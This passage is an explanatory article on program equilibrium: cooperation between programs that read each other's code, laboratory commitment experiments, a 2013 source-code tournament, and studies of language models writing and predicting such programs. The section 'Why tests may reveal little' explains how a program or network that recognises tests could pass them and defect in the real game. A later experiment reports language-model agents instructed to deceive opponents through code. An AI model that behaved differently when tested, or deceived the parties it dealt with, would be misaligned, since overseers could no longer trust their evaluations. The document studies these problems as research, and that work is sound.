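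The single threshold also depends on the unresolved question of whether DupocBot can prove, within its own limit, that one of its own searches fails. The answer affects the outcome of two pairings in the library, DupocBot against DBot and DupocBot against EBot. DBot and EBot both run DupocBot against DefectBot, and they cooperate with DupocBot only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails there. The results above assume that DupocBot can't prove that this search fails. If it can, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but for more cautious programs it is also possible at some low levels and impossible at some levels in between, so a little more information can rule it out. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether greater transparency helps in general, because a program that receives different information may also act differently.

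### Why slight noise doesn't ruin these equilibria

These results seem to conflict with Bagwell's finding that the slightest noise can destroy the value of a commitment. The difference is that Bagwell's follower is certain of what the leader has done, and so can dismiss a contrary signal as an error.

In the example with two conditional programs, the programmers are just as certain of each other in equilibrium, so whenever a program reads its opponent as a defector, the reading must be wrong. The program defects anyway, because it follows a rule its programmer chose before the reading arrived. A programmer considering a switch to plain defection therefore has to expect the other program to respond.

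If the programmers could choose again after seeing the readings, they would ignore good readings instead of bad ones. Even a player who was sure of facing a conditional cooperator would gain 1 by defecting, so both players would defect whatever the readings were. Binding programs prevent this, but they sometimes punish an innocent partner. With an error rate of 10%, each programmer loses 0.2 on average as a result.

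Huck and Müller's game shows the effect of binding the follower more directly. Suppose a device makes the follower play S after the signal s and C after the signal c. At an error rate of ε, the leader then averages 4.80 − 3.20ε by playing S and 3.20 + 3.20ε by playing C. Playing S is better at any error rate below 25%, and neither player needs to randomise.

But the follower wouldn't choose that device. If its device always played C, the leader would play C too, and the follower would get 4.80 instead of at most 2.40. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programmers want their programs to respond to the signal, because otherwise both programs would defect.

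### Cooperating on a single number

A belief about eight programs is still a detailed input. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each program receives only one number, which measures how differently the two programs make the present decision. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that they come from the same code.

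In the main example, each program receives a number and cooperates if that number is no higher than its threshold. The number is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus random noise, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and independently for each player. The example's payoffs are the running payoffs with 1 added to each, so we can use the running payoffs unchanged. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. The table shows what one programmer gets by changing their threshold while the other stays at 1.

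| New threshold | How often that program cooperates | How often the opponent cooperates | Programmer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 1.7 |

Lowering the threshold makes the program harder to satisfy and also widens the gap. The programmer's cooperation therefore falls twice as fast as the opponent's, but the opponent's cooperation is worth three times what the programmer saves by defecting, so nobody gains by changing. This holds even when the noise is as large as the threshold.

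Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium. Two programmers who both choose 0.5 cooperate half the time and average 1 each. Thresholds of 0 or less lead to mutual defection. The shape of the noise can also matter. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, with noise that has a single peak. In equilibrium, both programs have the same threshold, and it can't be above the peak. So if the noise follows a bell curve, they cooperate at most half the time.

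In principle, one bit of information is enough. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this model. For every individually rational outcome that the players can produce by acting or randomising independently, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium, and the measure need only take the values 0 and 1. The programs play the desired outcome if they receive 0 and punish if they receive 1. The signal is 0 only if both players have submitted the agreed programs, so the measure makes the same check that CliqueBot makes by comparing program texts.

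Someone still has to choose the measure, and different measures support different outcomes. The right choice can help with bargaining. In a symmetric game where each player's action contributes separately to the payoffs, as in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a measure that meets a few intuitive requirements leaves only one Pareto optimal equilibrium. That equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, so neither programmer has an efficient but unequal one to hold out for.

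A single number is also easier for a neural network to use than another network's weights. With full transparency, at least one of the two networks would have to take in a network as large as itself. Oesterheld and colleagues instead gave networks the similarity measure and trained each in turn to play its best reply to the other. Networks that started at random generally learned to defect. The networks reached partly cooperative equilibria when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to play a best reply against random opponents.

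The example works because any change in behaviour changes the number. Its programs differ only in their thresholds, so none can defect more without widening the gap. A cruder measure would again let an imitator defect undetected. For example, if two agents learn only that they come from the same base model, one agent's owner could retrain it to defect without the other agent seeing a difference.

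### Why tests may reveal little

A player who can't read the opponent's program may still be able to test it by giving it inputs and observing what it does. Duclaux and colleagues point out that the program could deviate undetected on any input outside the test set. For example, it could cooperate in every test and defect in the real game. Tests can deter this only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

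How much tests deter defection depends on how often a program mistakes them for the real game. Suppose a program defects whenever it believes the game is real. It always recognises the real game, but mistakes each test for it with probability f. If the program defects in any test, it is exposed and the opponent defects in the real game. After n independent tests, its programmer averages 3(1 − f)ⁿ, compared with 2 for an honest program. If f is 10%, four tests are enough to make honesty the better choice. If f is 1%, it takes 41 tests, and if f is zero, no number of tests is enough.

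Repeated trial runs of a neural network have the same problem, since a network that can recognise a trial could pass all 300 and then defect in the real game. Reading the program has an advantage here because a reader may find the part that checks whether the game is real.

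## Do people and AI models cooperate when they can commit or read each other's programs?

A game may have a cooperative equilibrium that real players never reach. Economists have studied people who can make binding offers to each other, programmers have competed in a tournament where programs could read each other's source code, and researchers have had language models write such programs.

### People who can pay each other to cooperate

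The laboratory experiments use a conditional commitment that the economist Hal Varian proposed in 1994. Before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player names an amount that they must pay the other player if that player cooperates. The players see both offers and then choose their actions simultaneously.

Suppose each player in the running Prisoner's Dilemma offers to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating. If the other player cooperates, cooperating yields 2, because the two payments cancel out, while defecting yields 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If the other player defects, cooperating yields −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while defecting yields 0. Cooperation is now the dominant strategy. Like tax audits but unlike CliqueBot, these offers work by changing the payoffs.

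Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, ran the first test. Cooperation roughly doubled, but the theory predicted that everyone would cooperate. It rose from 26% to 50.5% according to Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, and from 22.9% to 54.5% according to Bracht (2010), in *Contracting in the trust game*. Andreoni and Varian found some evidence that people's tastes for cooperation and equity also affected how they played.

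Charness and colleagues ran a larger experiment with three Prisoner's Dilemmas. They held nine sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with 16 participants in each, mostly students with high grades or scientific majors. Everyone played 25 rounds for small sums, with partners changing at random. In one session for each game, nobody could make offers. The table's last column covers only pairs of offers that, according to the theory, could lead both players to cooperate.

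| Game | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers | Joint gain from mutual cooperation | Both cooperated after adequate offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% | 40 cents | 54% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% | 40 cents | 60% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% | 20 cents | 29% |

The offers caused part of the shortfall, since about a third of the pairs failed to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. But players often defected even after adequate offers, because most such offers only turned the game into a stag hunt. In Game 1, for example, mutual cooperation pays 40 and 52 cents, and mutual defection pays 28 and 24. If the first player offers 12 cents and the second offers 16, mutual cooperation pays 44 and 48 and becomes an equilibrium. But a player who expects the other to defect still gets 4 cents more by defecting too.

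In Games 1 and 2, the theory rules out mutual defection after adequate offers because one player could have done better by offering more. Charness and colleagues doubted that many participants would reason this way. In Game 3, the argument doesn't apply to most of the adequate offers that people made, so the low rate there is less surprising.

Small differences between offers mattered more than the theory predicts. Mutual cooperation was about 32 percentage points less likely if an offer left the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A player who receives such an offer can punish the other's stinginess by defecting, without losing any money. Equal offers worked especially well. In Game 2, both players offered 9 cents 27 times, and both then cooperated in 23 of those cases.

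Bracht tested binding offers in a simpler game with 240 participants. An investor can either keep 2, leaving the other player, the allocator, with nothing, or hand the money over, and it grows to 8. The allocator then either splits the 8 equally or keeps it all. Like Hume's farmer, a selfish allocator gives nothing back, so the investor should not invest. In some sessions, the allocator could first commit to paying the investor for investing. A payment of 2 exactly replaces what the investor gave up, and a payment of 3 leaves the investor better off.

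When allocators could offer at least 2, investors invested 62.5% of the time, compared with 44.8% when they couldn't. The difference grew with practice, to 68% versus 30% in the final round. Investors accepted 93% of offers of 3 but only about 69% of offers of exactly 2, so many people again declined when accepting would have left them no better off.

### A tournament with visible source code

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong. Each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to answer "cooperate" or "defect". Every entry played one round against each of the others. Two cooperators scored 2 points each, two defectors scored 1 each, and when only one entry defected, it scored 3 and its opponent scored 0. An entry that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated,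 while its opponent scored as if the entry had defected.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three of 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. If everyone had cooperated, each entry would have scored 40, one more than the winner did. The average score was about 29, roughly midway between the scores for universal cooperation and universal defection.

Luck had a large effect on the ranking. Three functionally identical entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 because several opponents made random choices. A reader reran the tournament 100 times, and a different program came first.

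| Entry | What it did | Score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random with even odds | 38 | 32.03 |
| The Black Knight | Chose at random with even odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Examined its opponents, but defected against all of them | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated only with programs that always cooperate | 33 | 37.08 |

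The contestant selbram had meant to write a conditional cooperator, a program that ran its opponent and copied the result, with an extra check for opponents that didn't simulate it properly. Selbram had expected many more programs of the same kind, but there were none for it to cooperate with. One commenter thought that people who wrote sophisticated programs had prepared for sophisticated opponents, when most of the entries were simple.

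Seven of the 20 opponents nevertheless cooperated with selbram's program. Three of them cooperated with everyone and one was Sy's random program, but others examined the code and misjudged it. SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, which came last, cooperated because it found the word "quine" in the program's text. It would also have cooperated with a plain defector, whose code contained none of the words it treated as warnings. Another contestant noticed that their program cooperated with a defector and defected against itself, but did not change it.

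Time limits caused other failures. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so any opponent that simulated it twice ran out of time. HonoreDB's entry simulated it twice and scored 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting. Several other programs used timers to abandon slow simulations.

Quinn gained nothing directly from the delay, but lowering a rival's score helps when there is a prize for coming first. This makes the tournament weak evidence about a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where lowering the other player's score has no benefit in itself. It is better evidence that programmers who don't coordinate rarely write programs that recognise each other. The entrants also had to use a language that many of them hardly knew.

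### Can language models predict what a program will do?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models understand 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each program's source code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They checked the predictions by running the programs.

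The researchers also tested two altered versions of the code. For the masked version, they removed comments and replaced the names of strategies, such as "Tit for Tat", so that the models could not identify a program from its name. For the obfuscated version, they also replaced the names of variables and functions with meaningless strings. The table shows the share of correct predictions when the models reasoned before answering.

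| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The better models lost only a few points without the names, so they must have followed the logic of the code to a large extent. Reasoning before answering mattered more than the names did. Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights, was right about the original code 79.7% of the time when it reasoned first, but only 40.2% of the time when it answered immediately, which is worse than guessing. Programs that make random choices were harder for all the models to predict.

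These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at programming. Even a 12% error rate would be low enough for two programs to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma used as the running example, where the limit is 40% if defectors don't disguise themselves.

The test is weaker evidence about defectors that disguise themselves, because the people who wrote the 239 programs weren't trying to mislead a reader, and renaming variables doesn't change the logic. A player also faces a harder question than the one in the test, since a program that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator may still defect against the player reading it.

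### What language models write

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a language model, Kimi K2, write the programs. In each of ten stages, two copies of the model each described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program. The two programs played ten rounds of a base game, and each could read its opponent's current code while playing. Before writing its next program, each copy of the model saw the code its opponent had just used. The researchers repeated this ten times for every pairing.

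The model had one of three objectives. The first was to maximise its score. The second was to do so as cooperatively as it could, without deceiving or harming its opponent. The third allowed it to mislead its opponent through the logic or presentation of its code. The base games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and get 1 point for each coin they collect, but a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of that player's colour.

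A second language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' previous programs, and sometimes copied parts of them. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three kinds of agent generally did best against cooperative ones, which gave up some points to the others, but not many.

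The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. The model still adapted to its opponent between stages, and GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The programs themselves mostly responded to moves in earlier rounds.

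This weakens the experiment as evidence for program equilibrium, because tit for tat can secure cooperation over ten rounds without reading any code. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of visible code from that of ordinary reciprocity.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested which objectives would survive by simulating a population in which agents with above-average scores become more common. In the Coin Game, pure score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mixture.

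The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The approximation is loose, because the simulation compares only the average scores of three objectives, and nobody searched for programs that would have done better.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use ordinary programs as agents because one neural network can't interpret much of another's weights. A language model reads the opponent's program and writes a best reply to it. The model then repeatedly revises its program to improve it, using the scores from play and tests that check whether the code runs properly, while the opponent's program stays fixed.

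Lin and colleagues report that this solves several coordination games and a task in which players on a grid must work together to collect food. The players' interests largely coincide in these games, so the results show that models can use code to coordinate, which is easier than escaping a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a method that writes best replies will reach cooperation only if one of the programs already rewards it, as CliqueBot does.

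### How an opponent spots a probe

A 2026 forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, describes two attempts to write a general conditional cooperator. Both cooperate with any opponent that is "nice", in order to avoid the long chains of simulations that the ε-grounded FairBot can produce. A program is nice if it never defects against an opponent that it predicts will cooperate.

The first attempt runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. The post then gives an opponent that beats it with a trick only a few lines long:

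1. The opponent runs whatever program it is facing, but supplies an empty input where another program's code should be.
2. CooperateBot never uses its input, so it cooperates as usual. The opponent copies this action and passes the test.
3. The probing program tries to run the empty input as a program and crashes. The opponent responds to the crash by defecting.

The probing program therefore cooperates and gets −1, while its opponent gets 3. Blocking this particular trick wouldn't help much, because the opponent receives the code of the program it faces and can always distinguish CooperateBot from the probing program. Quinn's tournament entry would have passed the same test, since it cooperated with programs that always cooperate and defected against all others. DupocBot and the ε-grounded FairBot avoid this problem by examining how the opponent acts towards them rather than towards a stand-in.

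The second attempt edits a copy of the opponent's code instead of running it, replacing each simulation of another program with the answer "cooperate". If the edited program can no longer defect, the original counts as nice. The ε-grounded FairBot counts as nice because it defects only when the program it simulates defects.

But an opponent can exploit this edit too. Suppose it simulates the probing program against a plain defector and cooperates only if the result is cooperation. In a real game, the probing program defects against a plain defector, so the opponent defects. In the edited copy, the result is always "cooperate", so the opponent cooperates and passes. The author proposes replacing only the simulations that the opponent uses to predict how the probing program will act towards it. This also requires rules against disguising such simulations in the code.

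The improved program still has two problems. It contains no simulation of that kind, so it can't certify its own copy, and two copies defect against each other. It can also correctly judge an opponent to be nice and cooperate, only for the opponent to defect. In the post's example, the opponent spends up to one second simulating the improved program and copies the result, but defects if it runs out of time. This can happen because the improved program may take longer than a second to analyse the opponent's code.

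One reader suggested giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, some of which it could pass on to the programs it simulates. That would stop endless simulations, but a program could still run out of steps before reaching a conclusion.

### An organiser who runs the code

All these players could trust that promised payments would be made or that the code they read was the code that would run. Players outside an experiment usually lack such guarantees. In Santa Barbara, the experimenters' software made every payment a participant had promised. In the 2013 tournament, Mennen ran the same files that the programs read, and the rules barred entries from reading or writing other files, so none could tamper with a rival. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each program its opponent's real code and ran both, and they list this perfect transparency as a limitation of their work.

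Their deceptive agents could therefore mislead an opponent only through code that actually ran. On a private machine, such an agent could deceive without any skill by displaying tit for tat and running a program that always defects. The human experiments also depend on enforcement. With offers of 1.5 in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 after paying, but 3 if nobody can make them pay.
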